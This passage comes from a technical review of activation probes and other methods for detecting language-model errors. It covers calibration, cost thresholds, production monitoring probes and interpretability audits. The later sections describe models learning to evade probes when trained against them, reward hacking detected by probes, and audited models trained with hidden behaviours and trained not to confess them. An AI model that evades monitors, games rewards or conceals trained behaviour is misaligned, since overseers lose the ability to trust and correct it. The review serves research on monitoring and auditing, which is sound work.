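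They then trained separate probes to distinguish each kind of error from right answers. Using activations from the last token of the prompt, the probes had an AUROC of 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.69 on associated ones for LLaMA, and 0.92 and 0.63 for Mistral. The AUROC for token probability fell further between the two kinds of error, from 0.86 to 0.49 for LLaMA and from 0.89 to 0.46 for Mistral.

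Differences in the activations may explain this. By layer 25 of LLaMA, right answers and associated errors about different people have activations that point in quite different directions, because the model has brought in facts about each person. The activations for unassociated errors stay more alike across people. A probe can learn to recognise this generic state, but it is then detecting that the model isn't recalling much about the person. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether the result is true.

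Associated errors resemble right answers partly because the researchers defined them as errors that depended strongly on the name. They acknowledge this, and they found the same pattern when they altered activations in ways the definition didn't involve. Their conclusion still seems a little too strong. An AUROC of 0.69 is poor, but token probability did no better than guessing on the same errors, so LLaMA's activations contained some information about the mistake that the probability did not.

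Associated errors made up 16% of LLaMA's mistakes, but they were concentrated among well-known subjects. In the most popular of three groups of subjects, 14% of answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so about 29% of the mistakes were associated. In the least popular group, about 1% of the mistakes were. A test full of obscure names could therefore overstate how well a probe works on the questions people usually ask.

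Training the model itself to decline to answer had the same weakness. LLaMA declined 82% of new questions with unassociated errors after training on 1,000 errors of that kind, but when trained on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new associated ones.

A probe can also detect a real mistake without predicting whether the final answer will be wrong. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave small Qwen and Llama models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one. Their probe detected the planted mistake with an AUROC above 0.98. But its predictions of which of these problems would end in a wrong answer were close to chance, because its score was high whether or not the model recovered. The researchers had trained the probe to detect the planted mistake, though, and one trained on final answers might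 have done better.

### Errors repeated in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats every time. They generated 15 extra answers to each question and called an error consistent if all of them meant the same as the original. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, two Qwen2.5 models and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. Averaged over the four models and two datasets, the AUROCs were:

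| Score | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe, same dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe, other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail here, because the researchers had selected errors on which the samples agreed. The probe's average fell by 0.10 but stayed well above the other methods' averages. Tan and colleagues trained a separate probe for each kind of error, an advantage that a developer's probe might lack. In practice, confident errors are often a minority of the training examples.

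On the other hand, the comparison may make the probe look worse than it is. The researchers apparently didn't require the right answers to be consistent, so any part of the probe's score that reflects uncertainty would have counted against it.

Better models may still have this problem. Across Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion, inconsistent errors became much rarer with size, but consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' errors. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) classifies high-confidence errors separately because they persist when a model is given evidence against them.

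### A test on confident answers alone

The best reply to these results is that they mix different kinds of confident error. If a model learned a falsehood, its activations may not conflict with its answer. But if it has the right answer and a preamble leads it to give a wrong one, the two answers may compete, and a probe could detect the conflict. On this view, errors should remain detectable in models that have the right answer, even when the output looks certain.

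The nearest thing to a direct test is from July 2026. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three models on FinQA, where each question requires a calculation from a company's financial filings. Wang called an answer confident if eight further samples all agreed with it. Between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong. The probe read the activations averaged over the whole answer, and Wang compared confident errors only with confident right answers:

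| Model | Probe, all answers | Best output score, all answers | Probe, confident answers | Best output score, confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.786 | 0.692 | 0.766 | 0.615 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.764 | 0.705 | 0.701 | 0.550 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.776 | 0.657 | 0.755 | 0.624 |

For Qwen and Gemma, the probe's performance barely dropped on confident answers. The probe's lead over the best output-based score grew for all three models, and it also beat a classifier that combined four such scores. This is good evidence that activations can reveal some errors that the output doesn't.

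The lead was largest for sign errors and computation errors. In computation errors, the model's written reasoning included every figure it needed but the result was wrong, so they fit the reply fairly well. But Wang didn't check whether the models could answer these questions correctly under another prompt, so the test doesn't isolate errors made when the model has the right answer.

In a pilot on all answers, a probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights scored 0.625 using only surface features of the text. Comparing a probe's score with 0.5 therefore overstates the gain from what the model has learned. A probe that read the activations before the model began to answer scored between 0.70 and 0.73 on the confident answers, so much of the signal may reflect which questions the model tends to get wrong rather than the mistake itself.

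The probe also misses most confident errors at a realistic workload. If reviewers check the 20% of all answers it ranks most suspicious, they find 40% of Qwen's confident errors, 33% of Gemma's and 26% of Llama's. Choosing answers at random would find 20%. Asking each model whether its answer was true found 23%, 22% and 7%, respectively.

On TAT-QA, a second set of questions about company reports, the probe again led by 0.06 to 0.12. However, each model made only 44 to 74 confident errors, and for two of the three models the lead could have been due to chance.

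A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. In the Minerva-7B study, *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, a probe for truth was 77% accurate, but deleting the probe's direction corrected none of the model's answers. This limitation matters little for a warning system, which only has to predict errors.

### New topics and new styles

The third premise has the weakest support. When Tan and colleagues trained a probe on one of two datasets of short factual questions and tested it on the other, its average AUROC fell by only 0.02 for inconsistent errors but by 0.06 for consistent ones. Wang's two datasets look even more alike, since both involve calculations from company reports. Yet moving a probe between them lowered its AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16, and the transferred probe usually did worse than the output-based scores. A developer can't assume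 that a probe will transfer just because the new questions are about the same subject.

False claims that two models both accept are also easy to miss. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) trained a detector on both models' activations to find such claims (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*). Its AUROC was 0.82 on the kind of data it was trained on and 0.64 to 0.66 on unseen datasets.

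A change of style can break calibration even when the topic stays the same. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (November 2026) asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters whether news articles were real or fake. They used the logit lens to follow each model's answer and confidence through the layers.

On the original articles, the answer appeared around layer 22 of 32. Confidence then rose too high, and the last layers brought it back down. In one collection of articles, LLaMA-3-8B finished with 86.9% accuracy and an expected calibration error of only 0.016.

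The researchers then used fake articles that a language model had rewritten in the style of CNN or *The New York Times*, and real ones rewritten in the style of tabloids such as *The Sun*. LLaMA's accuracy fell to about 49% on average and to 37%, worse than chance, on the worst of four sets. Its confidence stayed near 0.95 through the upper layers, the final correction no longer worked, and its calibration error rose by 0.32. The same pattern appeared in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

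In a separate comparison, rewriting articles in a sensational or emotional tone raised calibration error by 0.22 to 0.40, while a neutral or objective tone raised it by at most 0.10. GPT-3.5 wrote all the rewrites, so they may be unusually uniform. Singh and colleagues also couldn't rule out that such text would make the models worse at any task, not just at judging the news.

The study used no trained probe, and at the last layer the logit lens only reproduces the model's own output. The study therefore shows that confidence, including confidence read layer by layer, can become unreliable when the style changes. A probe might be more robust, or it might have learned the same stylistic cues. A developer can check this fairly easily by rewriting the test questions in a few different tones and scoring the probe on each version.

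### Adding a second model

Tan and colleagues propose having a second model read the first one's answer. A probe on the second model's activations gives its own error score, $s_2$, which they combine with the first model's score, $s_1$:

$$s = (1 - \lambda)\,s_1 + \lambda\,s_2$$

The weight $\lambda$ is chosen on separate validation questions. The method relies on two models often making different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. Adding a second model raised the average AUROC on consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when the training questions came from the other dataset.

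Much of the gain seems to come from using a better model. On Qwen2.5-7B's consistent errors in SciQ, the original probe scored 0.825. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.874 alone and 0.879 when combined with the original, so the first model's activations added almost nothing. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best weight was $\lambda$ = 1, which ignores the first model. Small second models helped a little, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raising the score to 0.845.

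Gorbett and colleagues are less optimistic about relying on models to make different mistakes. They had 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, judge whether fixed claims were true. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

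Suppose that each model accepts 20% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, the average within a family for one kind of probe, both models accept 9.8% of false claims. With 0.26, the average across families, both accept 8.2%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but the second model accepts only 10% of false claims, both accept 6.3%. In this example, choosing a more accurate second model helps more than choosing one from a different developer.

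Mixing families had an even smaller measured effect. With that kind of probe, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and two from different families both accepted 8.9%. With another kind of probe, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixing families didn't help. Disagreement between two probes exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors.

This is consistent with the 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found. An open question has many wrong answers, so two models that are both wrong will often disagree, whereas two models that are both wrong about a true-or-false claim must give the same answer. A developer who wants a second model to expose confident errors should therefore choose the most accurate model available and have it answer the question before it sees the first model's answer.

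## Acting on a warning before the answer is released

If a detector flags "hydrogen gas" before anyone reads it, software can still withhold the answer and do something else. Whether it should depends on how often such warnings are right and on how the downsides of acting compare with the harm from the mistake.

### Where software can intervene

Acting on a warning wastes the least computation after the model has read the prompt but before it has generated any text, because only the pass over the prompt is lost. Software can ask the user what an ambiguous phrase means, look up a document, or pass the question to a stronger model. But a score computed at this point can't catch a mistake in a calculation the model hasn't begun.

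A probe can score every token as the model produces it. Software can then stop the reply, delete the doubtful part and let the model continue from an earlier point. This works only if the user hasn't seen the deleted text, so a chat product has to hold back its most recent tokens. At 50 tokens per second, holding back 20 tokens delays the start of the reply by 0.4 seconds, and the rest then arrives at the usual speed.

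The last chance to act on a warning comes after the model completes the answer but before the software sends it. At that point, a probe can read the tokens that carry the answer, and a second model or a person can check the whole text. But the developer has already paid for a full answer, and the user has waited for it. An agent reaches this point before every tool call, perhaps hundreds of times in one task, so a slow check on each call would be impractical. Such checks are better reserved for calls that are hard to undo, such as deleting files.

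The delays in this table are rough estimates:

| Response | Earliest point | Added cost | Added delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | After prompt reading | Almost no computation | Until the user replies | The user may not know either |
| Retrieve a source | After prompt reading | A search and a longer prompt | Often a second or two | The source may be wrong or irrelevant |
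| Use a stronger model | After prompt reading | The price of its answer | Time for one more answer | It may make the same mistake |
| Resample | During generation | All or part of another answer | Up to one more answer | The model may repeat the error |
| Abstain | After prompt reading | Almost no computation | None | The user loses some right answers |
| Send to a person | After prompt reading | Minutes of paid time | Minutes to days | People are slow and also make mistakes |

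Resampling is easy to automate, but it wouldn't have helped with the hydrochloric acid question unless the developer had also removed the school project.

Retrieval can also backfire. Liu and colleagues measured how documents affected Llama 3 8B's accuracy on trivia questions. The model got 71% right with no document and 89% with a correct one. With an irrelevant document it got only 58%, and with a document that the researchers had altered to support a wrong answer it got 36%. If a search finds a correct document with probability $q$ and otherwise returns an irrelevant one, retrieval helps on average when

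$$0.89q + 0.58(1-q) > 0.71$$

or when $q$ is above about 0.42. If the failed searches return misleading documents instead, $q$ has to be above about 0.66. These figures are for all questions. The model would do worse without help on the questions that a detector flags, so retrieval should pay off more easily there.

### What a detector does to 1,000 answers

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. A detector catches 70% of the wrong answers and also flags 10% of the right ones. Now suppose a better model makes only 30 mistakes, but these are more often the confident kind that activation scores tend to miss, so the detector catches only 40% of them.

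| | 100 wrong answers | 30 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 70 | 12 |
| Right answers flagged | 90 | 97 |
| All flagged answers | 160 | 109 |
| Share of flagged answers that are wrong | 44% | 11% |
| Wrong answers among the rest | 30 of 840 (3.6%) | 18 of 891 (2.0%) |

With the first model, withholding the flagged answers cuts the error rate from 10% to 3.6%, and nearly half the warnings are right. With the second, the error rate falls only from 3% to 2.0%, and eight out of nine warnings are false. If a person takes three minutes to check an answer, they need about seven minutes to find one error with the first model and 27 with the second.

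Weaker detection explains only part of this. If the detector still caught 70% of the second model's errors, it would flag 21 wrong answers and 97 right ones, and only 18% of its warnings would be right. Warnings become less reliable as errors become rarer, even when the detector doesn't change. Bayes' rule shows why:

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{flag})}{P(\text{right} \mid \text{flag})} = \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})} \times \frac{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{wrong})}{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{right})}$$

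For the first model, the right side is 100/900 × 0.7/0.1 = 7/9, which is a probability of 44%. For the second, it is 30/970 × 0.4/0.1 = 12/97, which is a probability of 11%.

The same correction applies to a probe's scores. Developers often train a probe on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Suppose it gives an answer a 0.8 probability of being wrong, or odds of 4 to 1, and this is accurate for the balanced training set. If only 10% of the answers in use are wrong, the odds fall to 4 × 1/9, or a probability of 0.31. If only 3% are wrong, the probability is 0.11. A developer who takes the 0.8 literally will check far too many answers.

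### When a check is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the probability that an answer is wrong, $c$ the cost of reviewing it, and $L$ the loss if a wrong answer gets out. Releasing the answer has an expected cost of $pL$. Reviewing it costs $c$, and we assume for now that review always fixes the error. Review is therefore worthwhile when $pL > c$, or

$$p > \frac{c}{L}$$

If a review costs $5 and an error costs $25, reviewing an answer is worthwhile when its probability of being wrong is above 0.2. Reviewing the first model's 160 flagged answers costs $800 and prevents $1,750 in losses. Reviewing the second model's 109 costs $545 and prevents $300 in losses. The second detector may still be useful, because some of the 109 answers may have a probability well above 0.2, and the developer can raise the detector's threshold to review only those.

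If review fixes only a share $r$ of errors, the threshold becomes $c/(rL)$. With $r$ = 0.5, it doubles to 0.4, and reviewing the first model's flagged answers saves only slightly more than it costs ($875 versus $800).

Abstaining needs a different rule because its main cost is the loss of right answers. If a right answer is worth $v$ to the user, releasing the answer has an expected value of $(1-p)v - pL$. Abstaining has a value of zero, so it is better when

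$$p > \frac{v}{v+L}$$

With $v$ = $5 and $L$ = $25, the threshold is about 0.17. An agent shouldn't use the same threshold for every action. Reading the wrong file may waste a few seconds, but deleting it could destroy a day's work, so a deletion is worth checking even when an error is unlikely.

### Catching invented names as the model writes them

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, so one score for the whole text is little help in finding what to fix. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score each token as the model writes, to detect invented names, dates, citations and similar details.

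To get training labels, the researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each such detail in the models' long answers and mark whether it found support. A person who checked 50 of these labels agreed with 84% of them. The simplest probe was linear and read a layer about 95% of the way through the model. For a stronger version, the researchers also trained adapters, small additions to the model's weights that make errors easier to read from its activations. A name's score is the highest score of any of its tokens.

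For Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROCs were:

| Test | Semantic entropy | Token entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The results on the medical and mathematics questions are encouraging because the probes weren't trained on those questions. But token entropy did slightly better than the linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B's short trivia answers (0.94 versus 0.92), so a developer who only needs to check short answers might not need a probe.

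At a threshold that falsely flags 10% of the supported details in long factual answers, the probe with adapters caught 72% of the invented ones, compared with 39% for semantic entropy. Even a 10% false alarm rate is a problem in long answers. If a reply contains 20 correct names and each has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

Withholding every reply with a flagged name would therefore block most good replies. Looking up only the flagged names, or marking them for the reader, would be a better use of such scores.

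Obeso and colleagues tested abstaining on short questions from SimpleQA, a hard factual benchmark. Software stopped the reply and substituted "I don't know" as soon as any token's score passed a threshold. Without abstaining, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Abstaining raised accuracy on the questions it still answered, but reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. Out of 1,000 questions, right answers would fall from somewhat under 240 to under 120. The researchers call this impractical for real use. The loss would probably be smaller on easier questions, where the model gives more correct answers confidently.

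The probes also target invented details, but many errors link real ones incorrectly, such as naming J.K. Rowling as the publisher of a Harry Potter book. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't reliably cover such false relationships.

A probe on one model can score text that another model generated, usually with an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.04 of what it achieves on its own model's text. A developer who uses a closed model could therefore run its answer through an open model and score it there before release. This requires an extra pass over the answer, and it works less well when the closed model is larger than the open one, probably because the smaller model lacks some of the facts.

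### Stopping when an answer looks right

Software can also use a probe to decide when to stop a model's reasoning. Models that reason in writing often reach an answer and then try again several times. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split such reasoning into sections at phrases like "wait" and "alternatively". They trained a small probe to predict whether each section's intermediate answer was correct, using the activation at the end of the section. Software could then accept the first answer whose score passed a threshold.

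They tested this with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 500 math problems. Letting the model finish gave 88.6% accuracy. Stopping at a threshold of 0.9 gave the same accuracy with 19% fewer tokens. A threshold of 0.85 used 24% fewer tokens and gave 88.2%, a difference of about two problems. Always stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave roughly 82.5%, while the probe reached 87.4% with the same number of tokens.

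The probe therefore saves computation, but it doesn't make the answers more accurate. The reported savings may be slightly overstated. Zhang and colleagues shortened reasoning that had already been recorded in full, after a separate model had located the intermediate answers. Software that stops a live model would have to find those answers itself, and the developer would have to choose the threshold using other problems.

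Choosing a threshold is harder when the questions differ from those the probe was trained on. On the mathematics problems, a probe trained on similar ones had an expected calibration error of 0.03, so a score of 0.85 meant roughly an 85% chance that the answer was right. A probe trained on logic puzzles had an error of 0.19 on the same problems, and its AUROC was 0.74 instead of 0.84. On harder competition problems, the probe trained on ordinary mathematics had a calibration error of 0.28. With an error that large, a threshold of 0.85 is a poor guide to how many of the accepted answers are right.

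### Correcting without a warning

Some methods change the model's computation all the time and don't wait for an error score. An early example is DoLa, from 2023, which compares the final layer's prediction with an earlier layer's. Among tokens that the final layer considers reasonably likely, it favours those whose probability has grown most:

$$\text{score}(x) = \log P_{\text{final}}(x) - \log P_{\text{early}}(x)$$

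Suppose that after "hydrogen", the final layer gives "gas" a probability of 0.60 and "chloride" 0.30, while an earlier layer gives them 0.40 and 0.05. The probability of "gas" grew 1.5 times and that of "chloride" grew 6 times, so DoLa chooses "chloride". The method is based on the idea that later layers contribute facts, while common but uninformative continuations already score well in earlier layers.

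Using DoLa would help only when the later layers improve the answer. In Halawi and colleagues' experiments with wrongly labelled samples, late layers in GPT-J copied the false labels, so DoLa would favour those labels. A developer can't tell whether the later layers help or hurt without testing the method on questions with known answers.

Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REVEAL*, use a different kind of correction to help small open models work as agents. They collected several attempts by a stronger model at each task, including both successes and failures, and replayed the text through the small model. Measurements of its activations, including J-lens readouts, helped them match comparable moments in the successful and failed attempts. They averaged the differences between the matched activations to get a direction $v$, which they add to the small model's activation before every response:

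$$h \leftarrow h + 0.5v$$

Readouts help to build the direction but aren't used to monitor the agent as it works, so the agent gets the same push whether or not it is about to make a mistake.

On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, this raised completed tasks from 30 to 35 for Qwen3.6-27B, from 18 to 23 for Gemma 4 31B, and from 3 to 9 for GPT-OSS-20B. With a simpler direction built without the matching step, the models completed 32, 22 and 6 tasks, so the readout-based selection accounts for only one to three of the added tasks per model. Qwen also processed about 76% fewer input tokens per task with REVEAL.

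However, Du and colleagues built the direction from attempts at tasks in the same benchmark and held no tasks back for testing, so the results don't show that REVEAL would help an agent with an unfamiliar task. A company with a fixed set of recurring jobs might still find it useful.

### Probes in production

Large AI companies already run activation probes on live traffic, but mostly to catch misuse or misbehaviour. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes were about as accurate as a language model used as a classifier, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

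The most useful design let the probe settle clear cases and sent uncertain ones to the language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, it made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. Real attacks are rare, like the 30 wrong answers in 1,000, so the researchers gave the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the missed attack rate when choosing the threshold.

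The same two-stage design would work for wrong answers. If a stronger model costs ten times as much per answer, using it for all 1,000 answers costs as much as 10,000 answers from the cheaper model. Using the cheaper model first and the stronger one only for the 160 flagged answers costs as much as 2,600.

Kramár and colleagues also found that a simple linear probe trained on short prompts missed 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts, because it averaged its score over every token and a short attack hardly affected the average. The version they selected scores short stretches of text and takes the highest result, and it missed only 3%. A probe for wrong answers could have the same weakness if it averages its score over a long reply with one false sentence.

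Anthropic has worked on similar systems. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes performed as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model, while adding almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a two-stage system cut the computation needed for monitoring by a factor of 5.4, and that adding probes reduced it further. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed systems that run a probe first.

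OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by activity review by a model, automated investigations and human responders. Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead. The overhead of probes alone is probably much smaller, since language models that review text are likely to use far more computation.

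A probe's calculations take little compute, but waiting for its scores can still slow a system down. A small study of agents, *The cognitive companion* (2026), reports no measurable overhead from a probe. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured the slowdown under a heavier load, with a 501-billion-parameter model serving 64 users at once. Software released each token only after the probe had scored it. When the probe shared the model's four GPUs, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth GPU cut the loss of output to 0.6%, but the system then produced about 20% less per GPU.

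That overhead seems acceptable for a chat product. A similarly designed detector for wrong answers should add about the same overhead, whatever its accuracy.

The developer also has to decide what happens when a score arrives late or not at all. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library that offers the two main options, inline and asynchronous probes. An inline probe can stop a request before the next token, but the model may have to wait for it. An asynchronous probe runs alongside the model without delaying the reply, but its warning may come after the user has read the mistake. If an inline probe takes too long, the software can either release the text or block it. Releasing it is reasonable for a trivia question, but blocking is safer when the next step is a payment.

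Developers also have to recheck a probe after the model is updated. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a probe depends on how a particular version of a model represents information. After an update, the old probe will still produce scores, but they may no longer mean the same thing. Checking this requires a new set of graded answers.

### Training a model against its detector

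Even if a probe can detect wrong answers, it is risky to use its score in training to reward a model for answers that the probe classifies as right. The model can lower its error score by giving better answers, but also by changing its activations so that the probe classifies the same wrong answers as right.

Training a model to lower a probe's score can leave its wrong answers unchanged. The two-coordinate probe from earlier, $\sigma(2h_1 - h_2 - 1.5)$, gave a wrong answer at (3, 2) an error probability of 0.92. If training moves the activation to (3, 6), the probability drops to 0.18. But if the later layers don't use the second coordinate, the model still gives the same wrong answer. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, so there are many more ways to lower the score without correcting the answer. Training reinforces any of them, so this can happen without the model intending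 to deceive.

Alfano and colleagues cite research showing that monitoring a model's written reasoning can become less reliable when training optimizes against it. The evidence is less clear for activation probes. They describe the probes' robustness to deliberate evasion as an open question, especially when probe scores guide training. The mechanism is the same, so a developer shouldn't assume that probes are immune.

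Training can also make errors easier to detect. Obeso and colleagues trained adapters to do this for invented details, and noticed that some versions admitted uncertainty more often when training did little to keep their outputs unchanged. This is only an anecdote, but this training favored revealing errors, whereas rewarding a model for low error scores favors hiding them.

Using a probe only to withhold a fixed model's answers creates no such incentive, because the model's weights don't change. But the incentive can return indirectly if a company trains its next model only on answers that passed the probe, because this selection favours the kinds of error the probe misses.

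Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) uses probes to detect when an agent cheats on a training task. It proposes that developers could then pause the run or repair the task that made cheating possible, which puts less optimization pressure on the probe than directly penalizing the model based on the probe's score. For wrong answers, developers could similarly use warnings to find and fix missing documents or badly worded prompts.

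A developer who does train with the score can at least check for evasion by grading random samples of the answers that the probe passed. If the average error score keeps falling but the share of wrong answers in those samples doesn't, the model has probably learned to evade the probe.

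## Whether inspection leads to better results

An hour spent reading activations is worthwhile only if the developer ends up with a better prompt than an hour of editing would have produced. Accurate readouts don't guarantee this, because they may show only what was already obvious from the output, or may not suggest any edit.

A fair comparison gives similar people or agents the same tasks and time, with and without readouts, and counts the failures they fix in cases they haven't seen. Suppose a prompt fails on 40 of 100 unseen messages, and a developer with readouts reduces that to 16. If a developer without readouts reduces it to 18 in the same time, ordinary debugging accounts for 22 of the 24 repairs and the readouts for two.

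This comparison is fairly easy for error scores because software can act on the score automatically. In the SimpleQA test, for example, abstaining raised accuracy but lost about half of the correct answers. Word readouts are harder to judge because a person or an agent has to interpret them and decide what to change.

### What novices learned from a lens

Lincroft and colleagues ran a randomized trial of PatchLens, the browser tool for looking inside models. They gave it to 32 people with no formal background in AI and gave 29 others Transformer Explainer, an interactive tutorial on how language models are built. Everyone then answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how these models produce text.

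The PatchLens group averaged 7.44 right answers and the other group 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer right answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more, so either tool could teach more, though a large advantage for PatchLens is unlikely.

The groups differed much more in what they tried. In the PatchLens group, 21 of 32 people wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 in the Transformer Explainer group. This is partly because PatchLens displays nothing until someone runs a prompt, while Transformer Explainer opens with an example loaded. Many of the new prompts were also tutorial questions with the subject changed. Still, writing variations on a working example is a good habit for anyone who debugs prompts.

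The study doesn't show that PatchLens makes people better at debugging, because nobody in it had a faulty prompt to fix. A person could know that models write one token at a time without knowing why a particular prompt fails, and plenty of people write good prompts without knowing how the model works. One topic in the test does matter for catching errors, which is the difference between a model being confident and being correct. It was among the three topics on which PatchLens users scored lowest and most overrated their own understanding.

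Before building the tool, the researchers held a workshop in which 13 philosophy graduate students used the logit lens on Llama-3.1-8B to explore their own questions. Ten finished, and nine of them found signs of something interesting. One student entered "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and saw "steward" rank highly in several intermediate layers before the model's final prediction of "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student was unsure how to draw any firm conclusion from this about the model's general behaviour. Another student produced more variants of a prompt than they had time to read.

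The students could use the lens, but they struggled to design an experiment around it. Someone debugging a prompt also has to design an experiment, one that tests on new cases what a suggestive word in one cell seems to show. A developer who already writes software tests would probably find this easier than a philosophy student would.

*From Attribution to Action* (2026) comes closer to real debugging. Eight machine learning researchers and engineers used an interpretability tool for two debugging tasks on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and described in interviews how they reasoned and what they trusted. Interviews with eight people can show how experts work with such a tool, but can't establish whether they fix more faults with it than without it.

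### Agents that look for hidden behaviour

Agents are easier to study than people because researchers can run the same agent hundreds of times and change only its tools. Most of these studies have tested whether an agent can discover a behaviour that researchers deliberately trained into a model.

The best result for readouts comes from natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in sentences. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, which gave it dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An auditing agent then had to find the motive behind the habits without seeing the training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability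 tools.

That is at least a fourfold improvement, although the better-equipped agents still failed in at least 85% of investigations. The rules also favored tools that read activations. To win, an agent had to show that the model knew its habits exploited documented flaws, and there are few ways to show this without the training data or the model's internals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also adjusted the grading to give more credit for evidence from internals, because they thought an earlier version undervalued it.

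The autoencoder's advantage disappeared when agents could search the model's early training data, which included invented research papers describing the flaws. Agents often found these papers almost immediately, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the autoencoder as almost a distraction in that setting. It also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found.

The same study tested sparse autoencoders, which split an activation into a few learned directions. They didn't reliably help in any setting. They could show that the model's activations represented chocolate in recipes, but not why the model kept adding it.

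Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, compared more tools on more models. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to some country, and then trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool and ended every investigation with ten guesses. Some of the success rates were:

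| Agent's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes varied openings for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. Tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the easier targets, but none did as well overall as the best methods that only sent text to the model.

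Some tools produced accurate clues when Sheshadri and colleagues tested them separately, yet the agent did no better with them. Sometimes it barely used the tool, couldn't tell useful clues from noise, or found a useful clue but failed to turn it into a hypothesis. The table also shows that extra information can worsen results, since processing it leaves an agent with a limited budget less for everything else.

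### The J-lens in an agent's hands

AuditBench didn't include the J-lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a smaller test that did. An agent received six transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 claims about what the model had represented internally. The agent could request readouts at any position. A judge scored its work on each claim out of ten, half for the answer and half for the evidence. These scores measure quality, so they aren't comparable with the success rates above.

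The agent did modestly better with J-lens readouts than with sparse autoencoders on four claims and worse on one. Its results with J-lens readouts roughly matched those with the natural language autoencoder on four of the six transcripts and were far worse on the other two.

In one of these, the model learned that it would be rewarded for even numbers, and it answered 42 when the user asked for an odd number. The J-lens listed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the agent considered weak evidence that the model suspected a test. The average score for the transcript was 4.5 with the J-lens and 10.0 with the autoencoder. A sentence can specify who is rewarding whom and for what, which the single word "reward" leaves ambiguous.

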